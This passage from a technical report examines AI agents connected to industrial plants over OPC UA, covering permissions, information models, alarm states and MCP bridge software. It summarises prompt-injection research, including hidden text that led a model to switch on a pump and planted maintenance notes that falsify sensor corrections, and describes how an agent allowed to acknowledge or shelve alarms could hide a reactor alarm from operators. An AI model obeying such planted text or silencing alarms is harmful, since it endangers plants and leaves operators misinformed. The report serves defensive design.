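Each of the 17 permissions concerns an operation on a node, and the remaining 15 positions in the list are reserved for future use. The permission check does not compare a request with a number, the time or the state of the plant. Permissions therefore cannot express any of the conditions below, though other features of the specification come close to some of them.

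| Condition on the agent | Nearest feature in OPC UA | What the plant must add |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint between 70 and 82 °C | Range properties on the variable | Enforcement in the server, the PLC or a command gateway |
| No more than 2 °C of change in 10 minutes | None | A limit that takes earlier writes into account |
| Cleaning only while the reactor is empty | The "executable" attribute of the method | An interlock in the PLC |
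| Changes only to carry out an operator's order | None | Approval of the specific change |
| Feed on only after cooling is on | A single method that does both | Sequence logic in that method or in a gateway |

A variable's range often does not limit what a client can write to it. The OPC Foundation's *5.3.2 AnalogItem VariableTypes* defines EURange as the values likely in normal operation, intended for uses such as scaling a bar graph. If a client writes a value outside this range, the server may accept it, reject it or clamp it to the nearest value within the range. Some certification tests once issued a warning when a server accepted such a write. *Warning on value outside EURange*, an entry in the OPC Foundation's bug tracker, objected to the warning because the specification states no preference among these responses. The OPC Foundation marked the issue as fixed.

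According to Beckhoff's *AnalogItemType*, engineers can choose among the three behaviours for each variable on Beckhoff's controllers. For the reactor, rejecting is safer than clamping. If the range is 60 to 88 °C and the model writes 800 because it misplaced the decimal point, a server that clamps sets the reactor to 88 °C, the hottest permitted value, while one that rejects leaves it at 80 °C. An engineer should also test which range the server enforces, because Beckhoff's example reverses the OPC Foundation's definitions, using EURange for the maximum range and InstrumentRange for the normal one.

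The range belongs to the variable, so it applies equally to the operator and the agent. A plant that wants to let the operator go up to 88 °C but the agent only to 82 °C could give the agent a separate setpoint variable with a narrower range and have the PLC copy accepted values to the real setpoint.

The OPC Foundation acknowledges several of these gaps in *Annex A Mapping to ISA/IEC 62443-4-2 (informative)*, which compares OPC UA with a security standard for industrial components. On input validation, the annex notes only that OPC UA ensures the correct data type, so a numeric setpoint will reject the word "eighty" but may well accept 800 when 80 was intended. OPC UA also doesn't define dual approval, in which two people must authorise an action, or limit the number of sessions per user.

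The standard partly supports restrictions based on plant state. According to documentation from Prosys OPC, a company that makes OPC UA software, a method's Executable attribute shows whether the method is currently executable. A server could set this attribute to false for a reactor's cleaning method while the reactor is full. That would block the operator as well as the agent, which is probably right for cleaning. Setpoint variables have no equivalent attribute that depends on process state.

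Another approach is to grant permissions only when the production schedule calls for them. *Evaluation of an OPC UA-based Access Control Enforcement Architecture*, by Leander, Čaušević and colleagues, describes a central service that decides what a client may do and puts the permissions in a short-lived token. The OPC UA standard already described this procedure, but no available software fully supported it, so the researchers extended the OPC Foundation's code. They ran the server on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer that stood in for a controller, and opened 1,000 connections under each condition. The average connection time rose from 115 to 324 milliseconds under light load and from 142 to 456 under heavy load. Two changes to the procedure then cut the time by more than half.

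An agent can tolerate such delays. However, they do not include the time the central service would need to decide on each request, because in the experiment it approved every one. With such tokens, a plant could let the setpoint agent write only during the cooling phase of a batch. If the phase ended early, the agent would keep the permission until the token expired or someone withdrew it.

Sequences of requests are harder to control because the server checks each request separately. An agent might need permission to increase the feed and to slow the stirrer, but doing both could let unreacted material build up in the vessel. If the two steps belong to one job, an engineer can write a method that performs them in a safe order and give the agent Call permission on that method alone. This doesn't help with combinations that nobody foresaw.

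### What servers and controllers support

Servers may implement all, part or none of the role model, and manufacturers may use their own permission system. An engineer who draws up a table like the one for the reactor therefore has to check whether the PLC can enforce it.

Several controllers can limit what each account may access. Beckhoff's *Access rights* describes permissions for whole namespaces and for single nodes. The product's default groups are much coarser, however. The "Users" group has full access to the namespace of the preconfigured controller. If an administrator adds an agent's account to "Users" because it looks like the ordinary choice, the agent could write to any writable variable in that namespace. The "Guests" group is too restrictive for an agent, since it can read only the server's standard nodes.

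CODESYS's *User Management of the OPC UA Server* describes access rights for services, such as writing, and for individual objects. Many PLC makers use CODESYS programming software, and ABB documents the same system for its controllers. B&R's *No access for unauthorized users* describes servers that can hide a node from a role and let child nodes inherit their parent's rights. The program on a B&R controller can also change user roles during operation, so in principle it could withdraw an agent's role when the process enters a dangerous phase.

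Operators of a plant with many servers also have to decide where to store the assignments of users to roles. Lusetti's master's thesis at Tampere University, *OPC UA Role-based access control in industrial automation* (2025), examines the options, and Prosys OPC's *Master's Thesis Recap* summarises them. Lusetti, who works at Prosys, found that support for the role model in devices and programming libraries was still limited in June 2025.

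With directory integration, the servers use the company's list of users and groups, so an administrator maintains each assignment in one place. If the directory becomes unreachable, the plant may lose its access definitions. Lusetti's design therefore puts redundant directory servers in a buffer zone next to the OT network, where they keep working if the link to the corporate network fails. With local mapping, every server stores its own assignments. This works on an isolated network, but it takes more maintenance, and assignments can become inconsistent between servers. As with trust lists, an administrator has to remove an agent from every server separately.

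A third option is a tool that distributes central assignments to local copies, but Lusetti reports that no such tool existed. Under every option, each server needs its own copy of the roles and node permissions because the server makes the final check.

Lusetti used a hypothetical plant for the case study because there was no time to interview people who run real ones, and concluded that the best choice depends on the site. The main objection to a directory is that operators might be unable to log in during an emergency. This objection is weaker for agents, because losing an agent's connection is rarely a serious problem. A plant could reasonably keep its operators' role assignments on each server and manage its agents through the directory.

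### A separate role or the operator's

The simplest way to connect a setpoint agent is to give it the standard Operator role. The agent does part of an operator's job, the role already exists, and the plant has tested its permissions. Reusing the role also limits the role proliferation that Lusetti warns of, where permissions for special circumstances lead to more and more roles. A site with a dozen agents would have many roles to maintain if each agent had its own role on every server.

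Sometimes an agent has to use one of the server's existing roles. A server may refuse to add roles and return an error when a client tries to create one. Some device standards also reserve commands for operators. The OPC Foundation's *6.7 OPC UA for RIO Security*, which covers remote input and output devices, requires a server that supports the standard roles to allow writes and method calls only to sessions with the Operator role.

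When an agent and an operator share the Operator role, both get every permission assigned to it. An agent that only needs to change a temperature can then also call the method that starts the cleaning, because the operator needs it. If an administrator later removes write access to the temperature setpoint from the role to restrain the agent, the operator loses it too.

The standard roles suited software poorly even before AI agents. In the OPC Foundation forum thread *best practice for users roles*, Patrick complained that the roles seem limited to people, while real plants also connect production systems, cloud services and other machines. In reply, Randy Armstrong recommended that when programs communicate without a person, roles be assigned to applications through the identifiers in their certificates. That suits an agent with its own bridge software. If several agents share a bridge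 and log in without separate user accounts, the server can't tell them apart and must give them all the same role.

Specifications and manufacturers can also add roles. The OPC Foundation's *5.9 Well Known Roles* adds one for OPC UA FX, an extension for communication between field devices and controllers. Where a specification sets permissions for its nodes, the OPC Foundation lets manufacturers add their own roles but forbids them to add permissions to the standard roles.

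Agents should have their own roles wherever the server allows it. Agents with the same job can share a role to keep the number manageable, such as a single observer role for every agent that only reads. The engineer should tie each role to the agent's user account, its bridge software and a signed endpoint, and keep that software out of the Operator role. If a device accepts commands only from operators, a command gateway has to enforce the agent's narrower limits, and only the gateway should hold the operator credentials.

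## Information models and the text an agent reads from the plant

Permissions limit which nodes an agent can write, but the agent must still choose the right one among what may be thousands. An OPC UA server helps by providing an information model, a typed description of the plant's data, units, functions and relations. The agent's language model receives this description as text, along with event messages and maintenance notes. Accurate text prevents many mistakes, but anyone who can write that text may also be able to steer the agent.

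### How a server describes the reactor

Each node has attributes, including an identifier, a name and often a description. References connect it to other nodes, such as an object to its components or a variable to its properties. Another reference links the node to its type, which works as a template. If engineers define a reactor type with a temperature and a setpoint, a client that can handle one reactor will find the same variables on others of that type. The OPC Foundation says that standards organisations, manufacturers and users can all define types. The security company Claroty explains that a client browsing the nodes also sees each node's data type, access level and description.

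Part of the reactor's node tree might look like this:

```
Reactor1                       object of type ReactorType
├── Temperature                variable, 81.0
│   ├── EngineeringUnits       °C
│   └── EURange                0 to 120
├── TemperatureSetpoint        variable, writable, 80.0
│   ├── EngineeringUnits       °C
│   └── EURange                60 to 88
├── Jacket                     object
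│   └── Temperature            variable, 24.0
│       └── EngineeringUnits   °C
└── StartCleaning              method
    ├── InputArguments         Duration (number), Detergent (text)
    └── OutputArguments        JobNumber (whole number)
```

The OPC Foundation calls knowledge of the units essential, yet its basic type for analog values makes both units and ranges optional. For the setpoint, an engineer can choose a stricter type, AnalogUnitRangeType, which requires a unit and a normal operating range.

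When a client reads a value, the server can also return a status code and two timestamps. The status code marks the value as good, uncertain or bad and can add a reason, such as a sensor failure. One timestamp comes from the value's source, and the other shows when the server received the value or last confirmed that it was correct.

A method lists a name, a data type and an optional description for each argument. The basic argument list has no field for a unit, so an agent may have to guess whether "Duration" is in minutes or seconds.

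### Companion specifications

Engineers at two plants could still describe the same kind of reactor in different ways. A companion specification prevents this by fixing the types, names and structure for a class of machines or an industry. It usually consists of a written document and a file that a server can load. For example, the OPC Foundation's *9.2.3 MeasuredItemType Description*, which covers weighing, applies one unit to the net, gross and tare weights in a reading, so a client can't read one as kilograms and another as pounds.

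On 20 April 2026, the OPC Foundation (2026) announced that it would convert all of its companion specifications (more than 430) into formats for AI systems. A prototype had already turned the core specifications into plain text, image descriptions and short passages that a program can search by meaning. An AI system can retrieve the relevant passage and add it to its input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

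The stated purpose is to help developers, integrators, manufacturers and plant owners use the specifications for engineering assistance, search, documentation, training new staff and AI agents. Holger Kenn, who leads the organisation's AI working group, said agents must be at least as correct and reliable as existing engineering approaches. He called grounding them in OPC UA an important step. The announcement includes no test of whether agents make fewer mistakes with the converted specifications.

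The OPC Foundation already provides some of this. Its *Specification Context for AI Applications* describes downloads for offline use and a search service for AI assistants. The service covers documents and has no connection to a plant. According to the Foundation's *Updates to Online Reference for Humans and AI*, it returns links instead of full text. An agent on an isolated plant network would therefore need the downloads.

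A companion specification describes a class of machine, but a particular machine may lack the optional parts or have additions from its manufacturer. An agent can learn from the specification what a "tare" is, but it has to check the server to find out whether this scale reports one. The reactor's upper limit of 88 °C is specific to this plant, so it isn't in any companion specification.

### Mistakes that a good model prevents

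Suppose the server stores the setpoint in degrees Fahrenheit, so that 80 °C appears as 176, and the operator asks for 75 °C. If the agent isn't given the unit, it may write 75, which is only 24 °C, and the reaction may stall. The bridge software can use the unit to convert the target to 167 °F. If an engineer later switches the variable to Celsius, the OPC Foundation requires the server to set the SemanticsChanged bit in the status code. An agent with the old unit in its standing prompt will miss the change if its bridge software discards status codes.

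Status codes and timestamps also help an agent detect stale readings. If the temperature sensor loses its connection at 10:00, the server may keep returning the last value, 79 °C, marked "uncertain" and with a 10:00 timestamp. An agent that receives only the number 79 at 10:20 cannot tell that the reading is out of date.

The tree structure helps the agent choose the right node. The reactor has two variables named "Temperature", and an agent that searches by name alone could report the jacket's 24 °C as the temperature of the contents. The agent can identify the jacket's variable by its path, which goes through "Jacket".

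This information helps the agent only if the bridge software passes it on. The variable list that Hofmann and colleagues gave their model has no detail beyond data types. In their example, "temperature" is an Int16, which holds only whole numbers, so a reading of 800 would be as ambiguous as in a Modbus register.

### What the model usually leaves out

An agent can learn from the tree that StartCleaning takes a duration and a detergent, but not that the vessel must be empty first or that cleaning irreversibly ruins any batch still inside. The tree also doesn't list the interlocks, such as one that blocks cleaning while the feed valve is open.

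Some fields in the standard give partial information. Analog variables can have a "Definition" property, which Unified Automation's *NET Based OPC UA Client/Server SDK 3.1.1.506* describes as a manufacturer's text on how a value is calculated. That text explains where a reading comes from, but not what happens when a client changes the value. A method's Executable attribute can show that the method can't run at the moment, but not why.

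OPC UA's state machines list a machine's states and the transitions between them, and can link a transition to the method that causes it and the events it produces. An agent could learn from this that StartCleaning takes the reactor from "Empty" to "Cleaning", but not that detergent would contaminate a product.

The Description attribute can hold any of this as free text, for example "Start only when the vessel is empty. Destroys the contents." A language model can take that warning into account, but the server doesn't enforce it. The warning also becomes wrong if someone changes the interlock without updating the text.

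Xia proposes a more structured "semantic node", which combines a value with a name, a definition, a note on its possible uses and an optional description of its source. The field for possible uses could state that a setpoint is for slow adjustments only. The proposal has no separate fields for preconditions, reversibility or interlocks.

Other consequences depend on the state of the plant, so nobody can write them down in advance. Opening a power line may be harmless at low load but overload other lines at high load. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) therefore calculates the effect of each command on a simulated grid before releasing it.

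An agent without good descriptions may have to learn by experiment. *PLCBench* withholds the map of the controller's objects, so its agents must infer what an object does from how the process responds. In a working plant, an agent shouldn't learn by experiment that a method named "SC_04" starts the cleaning.

### Who can write what the agent reads

Better descriptions mean more text in the agent's input, and that text comes from many people:

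| Text | Who can write or influence it |
|---|---|
| Companion specifications | Working groups and outside organisations |
| Node names and descriptions | Manufacturers, integrators, clients with the WriteAttribute permission |
| Event messages | PLC programmers, and anyone whose entries the message includes |
| Logs | Any client whose name or request the server records |
| Maintenance notes | Technicians and contractors |
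| Manuals and data sheets | Suppliers |

Logs can contain text chosen by attackers, which is easy to overlook because a machine writes the logs. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which concerns cloud services, gives the example of names in attackers' requests, which a faithful log reproduces. It recommends treating logs as untrusted input for a language model. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a survey, also lists logs and sensor inputs as routes for prompt injection and notes that the attacker needs no direct access to the system.

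An agent may have to follow instructions in text from the plant, such as a cleaning procedure, so it cannot simply ignore them all. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, therefore define planted text as prompt injection if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make, even if the text contains no instruction.

Suppose a contractor's note falsely states that the new temperature sensor reads 5 degrees too high. If an agent relies on the note, it may raise the setpoint to 85 °C to compensate. If the plant accepts corrections only from its calibration records, the note is a prompt injection. If the contractor is responsible for reporting sensor errors, the note is ordinary misinformation, and the agent would need independent evidence, such as a reading from a second sensor, to detect that it is false.

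### What planted text has achieved

In *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* (July 2025), the pseudonymous security researcher veganmosfet connected Claude to an imitation of a Siemens SCADA system. When the user asked for a summary of a document, hidden text in it led the model to switch on a pump. The user had earlier set write requests to automatic approval, so nobody had to confirm the command. In a follow-up, *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections* (2025), the same researcher tested several models with a SCADA tool, and all of them failed. These are demonstrations by one person and don't establish how often such attacks succeed.

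Text that accompanies a measurement can have a similar effect. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, used three language models to explain the actions of a simulated power-grid controller. Each reading came with a text field naming its source, which in practice might contain a SCADA tag. Text planted in that field made all three models reveal information from earlier in their input. The researchers ran too few trials to give a reliable rate.

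In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) ran a much larger test with industrial documents. They had five models carry out six tasks, such as turning sensor logs and technicians' notes into maintenance work orders, and planted instructions either in the source document or at the end of the prompt. Of 3,000 attempts, 65.1% succeeded, with a rate of 64.0% for maintenance. Instructions in the source document, the route that most resembles a planted maintenance note, succeeded 57.0% of the time.

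The choice of model affected the attack success rate most. Attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time on a Claude Sonnet model, 55.8% on GPT-4o, and between 83.8% and 89.7% on three small open models. A plant that keeps its agent off the internet has to run an open model locally, so the high rates on the small open models are a concern, although newer open models may do better. The outputs were documents, and Watson and colleagues did not test whether a false work order would lead to a harmful command.

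Requests to falsify information were the most successful kind of attack. In the maintenance task they worked 97% of the time. The Claude model never obeyed a request to override its task, but it falsified information in 45% of attempts. Watson and colleagues suggest that these attacks succeed because a correction to a fact looks like a normal request. The contractor's note about the sensor looks normal in the same way.

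All these experiments used synthetic documents or simulated equipment. Outside the laboratory, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found thousands of instructions to AI systems in the technical headers of web pages and another 221 in page metadata. People therefore already put instructions in fields that human readers rarely see, although this evidence comes from websites rather than industrial plants.

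### Defences and their results

Zhang and colleagues tested seven defences on 90 tasks in office work, software maintenance and online sales. The planted text was meant to change a detail of the task, such as the amount of a refund, while the agent continued the task. Changing a detail resembles causing a wrong setpoint more closely than giving the agent a new task does. The figures below are averages over five models.

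| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | Marks tool results as data | 15.6% | 98.7% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT, isolation only | Removes suspected injections | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| DRIFT, full | Also checks calls against a plan | 7.0% | 88.9% |
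| Progent | Checks calls against generated rules | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| ARGUS | Looks for evidence that supports each change | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| CaMeL | Accepts important values only from trusted fields | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Removing suspected injections gave the best balance, but it worked much better against injections that stated a goal than against false claims about the current state. With DRIFT's isolation, the first kind succeeded 2.4% of the time and the second 12.1%. Checks on individual calls did little because the manipulated call used a tool the task needed anyway. For the two models the researchers examined closely, DRIFT and Progent blocked at most 9.7% of the manipulated calls. OPC UA permissions have the same weakness because they don't depend on the value being written.

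CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks but left the agent almost unable to work. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this conflict more generally in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, where 34 of the 41 defences they reviewed could not support tasks in which the agent must make decisions based on what it reads. Controlling a reactor is such a task, since the right setpoint depends on the measured temperature. A defence like CaMeL might work better in a plant than in an office, because a plant can list in advance the few fields that a setpoint may depend on, but none of the experiments described here has shown this.

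*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested text planted in security logs and found that production models now largely withstand plain, direct injections. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that attacks from a public contest succeed less than 1% of the time on some recent models, but that stronger automated attackers still get through. A low attack success rate on a fixed test is therefore weak evidence that an agent can safely process untrusted text.

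Rafy compared defences for a simulated power grid and treated equipment descriptions and alarm notes as untrusted. A program that stood in for a manipulated agent issued 421 unsafe commands in 500 trials. A check of data types and ranges let all 421 through, a text filter let 210 through, and a simulation of each command's effects let none through. The simulation had an advantage because Rafy used the same grid model to decide which commands were unsafe. When the real limits of the power lines were 20% lower than those in the model, the simulation let 30% of the unsafe commands through.

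### Keeping free text away from write access

No filter in these tests caught every false statement, so a plant has good reason to limit what free text can influence. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent should accept each important value only from a source with the authority to set it. The reactor's target temperature, for example, could come from the operator's order or the batch recipe, but never from a maintenance note.

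Of the three agents at the reactor, the setpoint agent would receive only numbers, units, status codes and descriptions that an engineer has reviewed. The bridge software should keep its own copy of those descriptions, so that a later change on the server can't reach the agent before someone has checked it. The advisory agent could process maintenance notes, because it can only propose a setpoint to the operator. If a note warns that the cooling valve sticks, the setpoint agent won't receive that warning unless the operator passes it on.

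*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) tested separation in a related setting, using simulated household robots with text planted in their surroundings. When one call to the language model controlled all the robots, text aimed at one could affect the others. Giving each robot a separate call reduced the number of harmful actions but did not eliminate them. An attacker's note in the plant could still affect the setpoint through the advisory agent if the operator approved the agent's proposals without checking them.

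Removing free text does not protect against false numbers. In another test, Raval and colleagues shifted the grid's demand readings by 600 megawatts for ten steps, and none of the 30 explanations from the three models mentioned anything unusual. The shift was only about 1% of the grid's capacity, so a simple statistical check might have missed it too. Raval and colleagues propose giving the model a second, independent measurement and asking it to report any disagreement, but they have not tested this.

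## Alarms when an agent can read and answer them

When the reactor's contents reach 90 °C, the server sends an event to every client that subscribes to its alarms, and the operator's screen sounds a horn. An agent can subscribe to the same events. If it also has permission to call the alarm's methods, it can hide the alarm from the operator or mark it as seen, even if nobody in the control room knows about it.

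### The states of an alarm

The OPC Foundation's *OPC 10000-9* (2025), Part 9 of the OPC UA specification, defines how servers present alarms. An alarm combines several small state machines, so it can be active, acknowledged and shelved at the same time. The table is based on the OPC Foundation's *5.8 Alarm model*.

| State | Meaning | What changes it | Who normally uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | The problem exists now | The server, from the measured value | – |
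| Acknowledged | An operator has noticed the alarm | Acknowledge | Operators |
| Confirmed | An operator has taken corrective action | Confirm | Operators |
| Shelved | Hidden for a time as a nuisance | TimedShelve, OneShotShelve, Unshelve | Operators |
| Suppressed | Hidden because of the plant's state, such as a tank not in use | Server logic, or Suppress and Unsuppress | Automatic systems |
| Out of service | Hidden during maintenance | RemoveFromService, PlaceInService | Maintenance staff |

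None of these calls ends the active state. The temperature has to fall below the limit, or someone has to raise the limit.

A hidden alarm keeps changing state on the server, but screens typically don't display it. TimedShelve hides an alarm for a fixed period. OneShotShelve hides it until it becomes inactive, which is dangerous on a reactor that keeps heating, because the alarm stays active and can stay hidden. An engineer can set a maximum shelving time for both. An older call, Disable, stops the server from processing the alarm at all, and the OPC Foundation recommends never using it on alarms.

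Operators normally acknowledge an alarm before confirming it, but Unified Automation's *NET Based OPC UA Client/Server SDK* leaves the server's developer to enforce that order. On a server without this check, an agent could confirm that corrective action was taken for an alarm that nobody has acknowledged.

Severity is a number from 1 to 1000 that indicates urgency. The OPC Foundation's *4 Concepts* recommends values above 400 for alarms, which leaves lower values for other events. Permissions don't depend on severity, so an engineer who wants an agent to answer only minor alarms has to set the agent's permissions on each alarm separately.

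### What an acknowledgement means

The main standards for managing alarms are ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, and IEC 62682, which is based on it. Under their definition, as the consultancy exida summarises it in *Alarm Management*, an alarm must be audible or visible, address the operator, indicate a problem and require a timely response. The current edition of IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), puts acknowledgement and response in the same stage of an alarm's timeline.

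EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines acknowledging as the operator action that indicates recognition of a new alarm. The OPC Foundation defines it similarly and describes an operator as a person. Anyone who sees an acknowledged alarm can therefore reasonably assume that a colleague has noticed it and will respond.

OPC UA cannot check whether a person saw an alarm before it was acknowledged. According to the OPC Foundation's *5.7 Acknowledgeable Condition Model*, the Acknowledge call contains only the event's identifier and an optional comment. The identifier shows only that a program received the event. Acknowledging an alarm also silences it on every screen that uses the silencing function, so an agent in another building can turn off the horn in the control room.

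The plant's alarm statistics can also be misleading. OPC UA servers can report how many alarms are unacknowledged and the longest time any alarm went unacknowledged. If an agent acknowledges every alarm within five seconds, both figures look good even if nobody is responding to the alarms.

The OPC Foundation already lets a server acknowledge an alarm automatically, for example when the problem has gone away. Engineers can examine and test such a rule in advance, but a language model decides case by case whether to acknowledge an alarm.

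### The 90 °C alarm in three designs

Suppose the pump that supplies the reactor's cooling water weakens. The PLC has already opened the cooling valve fully, and the temperature still rises by half a degree per minute. The alarm sounds at 10:00. At 10:10 the temperature will reach 95 °C, and the safety system will shut off the feed. The operator can save the batch by starting a standby pump before then.

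The table gives suitable permissions for an agent that summarises alarms, one that proposes responses, and one that may acknowledge or shelve.

| Permission | Summarises | Proposes | May acknowledge or shelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive alarm events | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call ConditionRefresh | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write "proposed setpoint" | No | Yes | No |
| Call AddComment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Call Acknowledge and TimedShelve | No | No | Only on listed alarms |
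| Call Confirm, OneShotShelve, Suppress, RemoveFromService or Disable | No | No | No |

An agent that only summarises alarms can leave out something important. If the weak pump sets off 30 alarms, the summary might describe the low water pressure and omit the reactor's temperature. An agent that connects at 10:02 could miss the alarm, because a new subscription reports only later changes. To get alarms that are already active, its bridge software has to call ConditionRefresh. Permissions can't prevent a bad summary, so the operator's screen should keep showing the full alarm list, which ordinary code can sort by severity.

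An agent can waste the operator's time by proposing a response that would have no effect, such as a setpoint of 75 °C when the valve is already fully open. Several of the ten minutes may pass before the operator notices. According to ISA, a plant that designs an alarm under ISA-18.2 documents the alarm's cause, consequence and operator action. The screen can show that documented action next to the agent's proposal.

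Since this agent can't write the real setpoint or acknowledge the alarm, the horn keeps sounding until a person responds. The agent can use AddComment to attach its diagnosis to the alarm without acknowledging it. Other agents may read the comment, so injected text could also reach them this way.

Now suppose the agent is allowed to acknowledge this alarm. At 10:00:05 it does so, with the comment "Cooling flow low, monitoring", and the horn stops. At 10:01 the operator returns from another screen, sees an acknowledged alarm and assumes a colleague is handling it. At 10:10 the safety system shuts off the feed, and the plant loses the batch. If the agent had shelved the alarm for 15 minutes as a nuisance, the alarm would probably not have appeared on the operator's list. The server's audit event would identify the agent's session, but nobody is likely to check it within ten minutes.

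Denying the agent the Acknowledge and shelving methods for this alarm prevents both outcomes. This is another reason not to give an agent the operator's role. Some servers don't present individual alarms as nodes, so an engineer should test whether such a server can restrict calls for a single alarm.

Other settings give partial protection. An engineer can class the alarm as highly managed, which gives it special handling, such as a ban on suppression, if the server implements it. A re-alarm time of three minutes would bring the alarm back at 10:03, unacknowledged and with the horn on, but the agent could acknowledge it again. Re-alarming also may not help if the alarm is shelved and the screen hides it.

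The best argument for letting an agent acknowledge alarms is the alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, but OPC UA already has more predictable remedies. A suppression group hides dependent alarms while a chosen alarm is active, and time delays filter out alarms that switch on and off around a limit.

A plant has little reason to let an agent acknowledge alarms, at least process alarms. If an agent can safely acknowledge an alarm without telling anyone, the alarm needs no response from the operator, and under the standards it should not be an alarm. An agent with permission to start a standby pump can do so without acknowledging the alarm.

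### How well language models handle alarms

Recent experiments have mostly tested whether models can find the cause of an alarm and choose a response. In the two chemical-plant studies below, conventional monitoring detects the problem before the model acts, so the studies' figures don't measure how often alarms are missed or false.

In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) connected language models to a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test case for chemical plant control. A program called the model when an alarm began and at regular intervals. The model chose from a fixed set of actions, such as changing a setpoint within limits, and software checked each choice before carrying it out. Alhazmi ran each configuration three times on each of 13 scenarios.

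| Configuration | Runs kept within all hard limits | Runs in which the model named the right cause at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Basic control alone | 24 of 39 | – |
| Engineered advanced control | 39 of 39 | – |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 39 of 39 | 84.6% |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 of 39 | 82.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 of 39 | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 of 39 | 74.4% |

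The last column is scored leniently, because a model could name several causes during a run and get credit if one was right. The surrounding software also helped the models a lot. With the same information and checks, a simple table of rules kept the plant within its limits just as often as the best model. But in the 15 runs where basic control alone led to a shutdown, the rules identified the cause only twice, while Sonnet-5 at high effort identified it in all 15. These results support letting a model diagnose alarms more than they support letting it control the plant.

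In its one failure, Sonnet-5 at low effort misdiagnosed a change in reactant composition as a sticking valve, and the plant shut down. Every action it took had passed the software's checks. At high effort, the same model found the right cause and kept the plant running.

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated a plant with a reactor, a distillation column and 22 alarms. When no agent intervened, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. With checks on their actions, agents using GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B reduced the number of stops to between five and eight.

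The type of check mattered most for the weaker Llama 3.2 3B. There were 13 stops when nothing checked its actions, 7 when fixed rules did and 15 when a language model did. In four scenarios where the column lost cooling, no single action available to the agent could have prevented a stop. Quickly acknowledging an alarm in such a case could lead the operator to wrongly believe the problem was under control.

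Alarm floods remain difficult. In *Every Alarm Has a Cause*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) generated floods on simulated telecom networks, where one fault sets off alarms on many devices. A language model ranked the true cause first 60.0% of the time, or 62.5% when it could query a map of the network. A one-line rule that picked the device with the earliest critical alarm scored 65.0%. Chemical plants may differ from telecom networks, but OPC UA can mark the first alarm in a group of related ones, so a plant can try that rule before paying for a model.

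An experiment with human operators gives another reason not to treat acknowledgements as a sign of success. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) compared operators given prioritised alarms and digital procedures with a group that also had AI decision support. In one scenario, the operators with AI support worked more accurately and had fewer alarms. In the most complex scenario, they acknowledged alarms at a higher rate but did no better on the other measures.

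CISA and its partner agencies warn that AI may generate alarm errors, which add to operators' cognitive load, distract them and can lead to further human error. They also warn that operators who rely too much on AI may miss safety information when the AI misses it. An agent that summarises alarms at the reactor could cause either problem, by reporting alarms that don't exist or by omitting the one at 90 °C.

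### Alarms about the agent

Alarms can also inform people about the agent's own behaviour. OPC UA lets engineers attach an alarm to a calculated value as well as a measured one. The server or a command gateway could therefore count an agent's requests and raise an alarm when the count crosses a limit.

A refused write can result from a model's mistake, a configuration error or an injected instruction. The observer agent has no reason to write anything, so even one refusal is worth investigating. For the setpoint agent, counting refusals over time makes more sense. The plant should also monitor successful writes. If the setpoint agent normally changes the temperature a few times an hour, five changes in ten minutes might mean it is stuck in a loop.

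To detect a lost connection, the bridge software could update a variable every few seconds, and the server could raise an alarm when the updates stop. The PLC would keep the last setpoint, but the operator needs to know that the agent is no longer adjusting it. The OPC Foundation requires an alarm for a similar failure, in which an alarm server loses contact with the system that supplies its alarms.

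Another useful type is the discrepancy alarm, which sounds when a value fails to reach its target in time. After the agent writes 75 °C, for example, the server could allow 30 minutes for the temperature to come within one degree of that target. If the cooling valve was already fully open, this alarm would reveal the problem even though the agent had reported success.

Only some of these events should trigger an operator alarm. If the setpoint agent disconnects during a batch, the operator has to take over, so an alarm is appropriate. A refused write by the observer agent usually needs no action from the operator, so a message to the engineers or security staff is enough. Sending every such event to the operator would add to the load that CISA warns about.

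The agent itself should have no permission to acknowledge, shelve or suppress any of these alarms, or to change their limits.

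## Bridge software and the identity an agent presents

The permissions a plant sets for an agent apply to the agent's bridge software. The language model doesn't connect to the PLC itself, so the bridge logs in, and the server checks the bridge's certificate and user account. If several people or agents share a bridge, the server can't identify which of them made a request.

### From a tool call to a write

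Many bridges use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting language models to external tools. Such a bridge acts as an MCP server that offers tools to the agent's runner, and as an OPC UA or Modbus client that sends requests to the PLC.

The runner requests the tool list from the bridge and includes it in the model's input. Each entry gives a tool's name, its arguments and a description in plain words. Glama, a directory of MCP servers, shows the code of a small Python bridge named OPCUA-Control, which has five tools: two read values, two write them and one browses the nodes.

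To set the reactor to 75 °C, the model names a write tool and supplies a node identifier and a value. The runner sends these to the bridge in a message like the one below, adapted from an example in Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update*:

```
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "write_opcua_node",
    "arguments": { "node_id": "ns=2;i=3", "value": "75" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
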